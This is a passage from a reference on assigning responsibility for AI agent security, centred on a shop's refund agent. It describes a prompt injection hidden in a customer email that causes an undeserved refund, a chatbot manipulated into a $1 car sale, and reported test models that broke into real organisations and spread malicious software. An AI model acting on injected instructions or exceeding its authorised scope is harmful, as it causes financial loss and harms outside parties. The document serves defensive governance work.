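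This works because most ordinary security failures can be traced to one layer. If an attacker exploits an unpatched operating system, the party responsible for patching it is at fault. Responsibility for the shop's injected refund is harder to assign because a customer wrote the text, the model followed it, the harness made the call, the payment provider accepted a valid credential, and the shop's own rules allowed the amount.

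Microsoft therefore adds three layers for AI: the platform that runs the model, the application around it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs the work at a layer is generally responsible for its security. Google Cloud divides responsibility in a similar way for its agent platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, and the customer manages access, secures its own applications, monitors them for incidents and complies with the law.

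### Who owns prompt injection

AWS's *Prompt injection security* says that AWS secures Bedrock, its service for running models, but that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It compares this to the division of responsibility for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. The database provider secures the database, and the customer has to keep such commands out of its application's queries.

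A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the attacker's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy because a model's prompt doesn't separate the two. The shop could follow every item on AWS's list and the model might still act on the instructions in the email. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* gives customers a more realistic duty, which is to enforce limits outside the model.

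Only the model provider can make the model itself harder to deceive. Chen and colleagues found large differences between models in their adaptive tests. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of AI security risks, lists prompt injection as one that both the model's creator and the company building on the model can mitigate.

The most detailed division is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards body OASIS Open. In its example, a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data, and four parties are accountable for different parts of the failure:

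- The model provider answers for how easily the base model falls for injections, and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for keeping the damage inside one customer's systems.
- The application developer answers for input checks, guardrails and limits on what the chatbot can reach.
- The deployer answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may use, and responding to the incident.

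CoSAI wants this to shift the question from whose fault an incident is to which layer's controls failed. That helps when a control failed, but in the case of the undeserved $90 refund, the container held, the shop's policy engine applied its rules correctly, and the developer built what the shop ordered. Nothing failed except the model, whose susceptibility everyone knew about. The loss follows from the shop's decision to let the agent refund up to $100 unsupervised, so whoever made that decision is responsible for it.

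In AWS's worked example of an injection, the attacker claims to be the chief executive and asks for credit card numbers. A policy engine refuses the database query because the agent may read only the product catalogue. The shop's support agent is harder to restrict because it needs access to payments, so its equivalent rule would have to distinguish between refunds. AWS supplies the controls in the example, but the customer has to set them up and write the rules.

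### Agents that exceed their task

Google holds the company building on the model entirely responsible for what it calls rogue actions, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, because that company controls the safeguards Google lists, such as tool permissions and user approval. But Google also lists mistakes in planning and reasoning as a cause, and the company can do little about those except choose another model.

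CoSAI ties responsibility to how independently the agent works. If a person starts or approves every step, the user's organisation is accountable. If the agent works under supervision, the application developer is accountable. If people handle only exceptions, the developer and the agent platform provider share accountability. The shop's agent pays small refunds by itself and sends larger ones to staff, so its category depends on whether anyone monitors the small refunds. If staff gradually stopped monitoring them, part of the accountability would pass to the platform provider without any new agreement. Shared accountability also conflicts with CoSAI's own principle that each activity has exactly one accountable party.

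AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also sorts agents by independence and calls for stronger monitoring and shut-off switches for more independent agents. It helps a deployer choose controls but doesn't assign responsibility for them.

NIST is still developing its "control overlays", which will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. According to NIST (2026), the volume on agents is the last of five, and the series is due to be finished in 2027. NIST says the overlays focus on protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a hallucination such as an invented returns policy doesn't obviously violate any of these. The overlays will also deal more with which controls an organisation should use than with who must run them. CoSAI presents its framework as a complement that defines who carries out the tasks NIST sets.

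| Source | Prompt injection | Agent exceeds its task | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Customer, with filters in Microsoft's platform | Customer, through access and settings | No separate duty |
| AWS | Customer | Customer, through limits outside the model | Customer, by validating output |
| Google | Model creator and builder | Builder | No separate risk |
| CoSAI | Four parties, each for its own part | Depends on the agent's independence | No separate component |
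| NIST overlays | In preparation | In preparation | Not an obvious fit |

### Gaps between the divisions

False answers are the largest gap because these documents are about security, and a model can invent a 90-day returns policy without being attacked. Google comes closest to covering them when it discusses models that infer private facts about people. It treats a true inference as a possible privacy incident and a false one as a "factuality issue", but its catalogue has no entry for factuality issues.

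Costly loops leave a similar gap in responsibility. Google's entry on overloading a model service covers attackers who send expensive queries, but no attacker caused the shop's overnight retries. CoSAI assigns platform providers to supply rate limits and deployers to monitor tool use. But a rate limit only caps a loop's speed, so a slow loop can still run for weeks.

Responsibility for the text in a prompt can also be unclear. CoSAI lists who is responsible for each kind of text. On a managed platform, the customer (here, the shop) is responsible for whatever the user types and shares responsibility for retrieved documents with the platform provider. An email to the support agent is arguably both user input and a retrieved document. The shop's contract should settle who is responsible for it, because an injection would arrive in the email.

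A supplier also can't report a failure that it never sees. AWS states that neither it nor the model providers access customers' prompts and responses in Bedrock. That protects the shop's customers, but it also means that nobody outside the shop will notice a hidden instruction in an email. For some Google Cloud services, authorised employees may examine flagged prompts, and Google can suspend a customer for serious or repeated abuse. These reviewers look for misuse by the account holder, so they would be unlikely to flag a polite promise of 90 days. A mistaken suspension would also leave every ticket unanswered until the shop found another model.

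In its framework, CoSAI establishes who is accountable and what evidence they should keep, but deliberately leaves compensation and penalties to contracts and the law.

### Air Canada and the company's own words

NVIDIA's sandbox guidance makes the user responsible for inaccurate model output. The user here is the developer or company running the agent, which at the shop would be the shop itself. The guidance can therefore be reconciled with *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the company responsible for its chatbot's false statement, not the customer who relied on it.

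When Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't grant that fare after travel. He bought the ticket, and Air Canada refused the claim.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, found negligent misrepresentation. Its reasoning had four steps:

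1. The airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
2. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for its answers just as it was for an ordinary page.
3. The customer could reasonably rely on the answer. He had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.
4. He lost money because he relied on it.

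Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and rejected the argument. The total award was C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and it doesn't establish that a language model invented anything, because the airline offered no evidence of how its chatbot worked. Moffatt's claim also depended on a loss caused by relying on the chatbot's answer. The shop's customer had bought her shoes seven weeks before the agent told her about the 90-day period, so she can't have bought them because of it. Under the tribunal's reasoning, she might recover little more than the postage for a rejected return, although consumer or contract law could give her a better claim. A customer who received the same answer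 before buying would be in much the same position as Moffatt.

Deliberate manipulation is different because someone who tricks a chatbot into making a promise can hardly claim to have relied on it reasonably. CoSAI mentions a customer who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for $1.

Later cases against other defendants have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation that ChatGPT had produced for a journalist. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist hadn't believed the output. The decision would be of limited help to a shop, because customers have good reason to believe what a seller tells them about its own returns policy. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a supplier of hiring software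 on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The decision shows that a deployer may not be the only defendant, though it didn't find the supplier liable.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. A shop that builds its support agent on someone else's model is both, because putting a system into service for its own use also makes it a provider. The model's maker has separate duties for the model.

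| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models and inform the companies that build on them | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | System provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Manage risk, keep records and design for accuracy and human oversight in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | System provider | 2 December 2027 |
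| Follow instructions, assign competent supervisors, monitor and keep logs in those uses | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| The same high-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products | Both | 2 August 2028 |

The last three rows show dates that an amending law postponed from those in the original Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

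An agent that answers emails and refunds shoe purchases probably isn't high-risk. The main duty under the Act would then be to tell customers that they are writing to an AI. The Act doesn't require the shop to check each answer against its returns policy, and it doesn't give a misled customer a general right to compensation, so she would rely on national contract and consumer law. The EU's new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the purely financial loss from a broken refund promise.

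### A US guide to incidents caused by agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they can also apply to deployers.

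Several of the practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* would suit the shop. Under these practices, operators should define the intended scope of each agent's actions and plant decoys that reveal access outside that scope. Their shutdown policy should cover both unwanted actions and the loss of a monitor, so the shop would pause automatic refunds whenever the injection detector is down. Before restarting an agent, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network rules and the shutdown mechanism work.

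National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" covers significant actions that undermine the operator's limits and that nobody instructed. An action that an attacker caused through prompt injection counts as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. If the support agent mistakenly refunds every order shipped that day, that could be a control incident, but the same refunds would be an ordinary security incident if a hidden instruction in an email caused them.

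The distinction between the two kinds of incident makes sense for research on why agents misbehave, but staff who find 300 unexplained refunds don't yet know the cause. If the shop assigns each kind to a different team, each team may wait for the other to act. One person should have the authority to stop the agent first and classify the incident afterwards.

### A test network between two companies

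In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had run the tests with Irregular, a contractor that evaluates the security risks of AI models.

The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, and reports that Anthropic mainly blamed failures in the harness and in operations. That explanation does not settle who was responsible for the network boundary. A contractor that builds a test environment could close the connection, and the company that supplies the model and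 tells it that it is offline could refuse to start the test until someone has proved that the environment is offline.

One failed attempt to reach an outside address would have been enough proof to begin with. The contract should make one company responsible for that check before every run and let either company stop the test. CoSAI's principle of a single accountable party applies here, although CoSAI's eight roles don't include an evaluation contractor.

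The organisations that the models broke into had no contract with either company. An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the US guide overlooks such victims. He counts about 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents from four AI companies between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His wider tally exceeds 80, but it is his alone and he has a commercial interest in the subject. He also gives examples of slow notice, including OpenAI telling Australia about the breach of Services Australia's Medicare portal 84 days afterwards.

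His practical advice applies to the shop too. An outside company may hold the record of what an agent did, so the party affected by those actions should keep its own logs. For the shop, the most useful log is the payment provider's.

### A division for the support agent

The next two tables are this reference's own synthesis and don't come from any of the frameworks or laws above. The first applies when the shop runs the harness on rented cloud machines and reaches the model through a provider's API. "Answers for harm" refers to who would normally face the customer's claim and who might then owe the shop something. Local law and the actual contracts could change either answer.

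| Layer | Who configures it | Who can see it fail | Who can stop it | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and container | Cloud provider for the host, platform engineers for the container | Each for its own part | Either | Shop; cloud provider under its contract |
| Network | Platform engineers | Platform engineers, but not misuse of a permitted address | Platform engineers | Shop |
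| Credentials | Platform engineers and the payment provider | Both, from unusual use | Either, by revoking them | Shop; payment provider for its own errors |
| Model | Model provider trains it, AI engineers choose it and write its instructions | AI engineers, from its output | AI engineers, or the provider by cutting off access | Shop; model provider under its contract |
| Detectors | AI engineers | AI engineers, if they check samples by hand | AI engineers | Shop |
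| Tool policy | AI engineers write it, the refunds manager approves it | Finance staff, from payment records | AI engineers or the incident lead | Shop; an outside developer for faulty work |
| Business rules | Refunds manager | Refunds manager, from losses and complaints | Refunds manager | Shop |
| Human approval | Support manager | Support manager, with planted test requests | Support manager | Shop, not the individual reviewer |
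| Incident response | Incident lead | Anyone affected, including customers | Incident lead | Shop; suppliers for incidents in their own services |

Unlike the others, the last column hardly varies. The shop answers to its customers even for failures in parts that it can't configure and sometimes can't see. Its contracts therefore need to cover notice of incidents and model changes, access to logs, and a contact who can act at night. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* confirms that AWS handles incidents in the service itself, while the AWS customer handles its own side. A refund triggered by prompt injection would be on the AWS customer's side, even if the model had been easy to deceive.

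The approval row lists the shop as responsible because a tired reviewer should not bear the blame. AWS warns that requiring approval for every action shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail".

The second table shows how control changes if the shop buys a complete support service or runs an open model itself.

| Layer | Managed service | Model reached by API | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
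| Kernel and container | Vendor | Shop, on the cloud provider's hosts | Shop, including the model's servers |
| Network | Vendor | Shop | Shop, and prompts can stay inside it |
| Credentials | Shop grants and revokes them, vendor stores them | Shop | Shop |
| Model | Vendor chooses and updates it | Provider updates it, shop chooses the version | Shop does both, and the maker can't switch it off |
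| Detectors | Vendor, with some settings for the shop | Shop, perhaps with the provider's filters | Shop, which can also read activations |
| Tool policy | Shop, within the vendor's settings | Shop | Shop |
| Business rules | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Human approval | Shop, using the vendor's screens | Shop | Shop |
| Incident response | Vendor for the service, shop for refunds and customers | Shop, with the provider's help on the model | Shop |

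Microsoft recommends starting with ready-made services because they require the least expertise. Microsoft sells such services, but the advice is reasonable for a small shop. A ready-made service reduces the shop's work but doesn't change the answer to the customer's claim. It also removes some ways of stopping the agent. A shop that can't end the vendor's process can still revoke the payment credential, so it should keep that credential under its own control and test revoking it.

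If the shop hosts the model itself, it can keep every prompt private, freeze the model's version and use the detectors that need activations. But it loses the provider's filters, and CoSAI makes the shop accountable for all AI-specific security. A shop without specialists would probably end up less protected than before.

### Platform engineers and AI engineers

The deployer usually splits responsibility between platform engineers, who look after containers, networks, identities and quotas, and AI engineers, who look after prompts, the harness, detectors and tools. Each team therefore has only part of the evidence. During the overnight retries, the platform team could see thousands of successful connections, while the AI team's logs would show the same refund failing each time. Including a shared ticket number in every prompt, tool call and payment request would let either team join the two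 records.

Some controls need both teams. AI engineers set the step limit in the harness, and platform engineers set a spending quota outside it as a backup. Data access also needs both. In the AWS and SANS guidance, as Help Net Security describes it, the company's existing access system filters records before they reach the model, so an agent can't fetch anything that the person it acts for couldn't. The platform team normally runs that system, but only the harness can supply the identity of the customer the ticket belongs to.

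Credentials can cause problems if neither team takes charge of them. If the shop's support agent and its stock-ordering agent shared a key, revoking it would stop both, and the payment log wouldn't show which one had issued a refund. In a concept paper, NIST proposes giving each agent its own identity instead, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST is still asking industry how to issue, update and revoke these identities, so the shop can't wait for a finished standard.

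The refunds manager should write the refund policy and review the losses each month. An engineer can turn "no refund over $100 without approval" into code, but the amount is a decision about money and customers.

The teams also need to agree in advance on who may stop the agent. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute pause rule only after the attack on Hugging Face. In CoSAI's example, which has five levels of intervention, a senior operator authorizes a pause within a minute of a policy breach, and an incident commander authorizes a halt within ten seconds of a safety violation. Nobody can read an alert, understand it and decide in ten seconds, so the platform has to make that halt automatically, and the named person should decide when the agent may start again. CoSAI asks teams to test the human override every quarter for supervised agents, and monthly or after each deployment for more independent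 ones. The shop could run such a test on a quiet morning, with one member of each team present and a real refund waiting in the queue.
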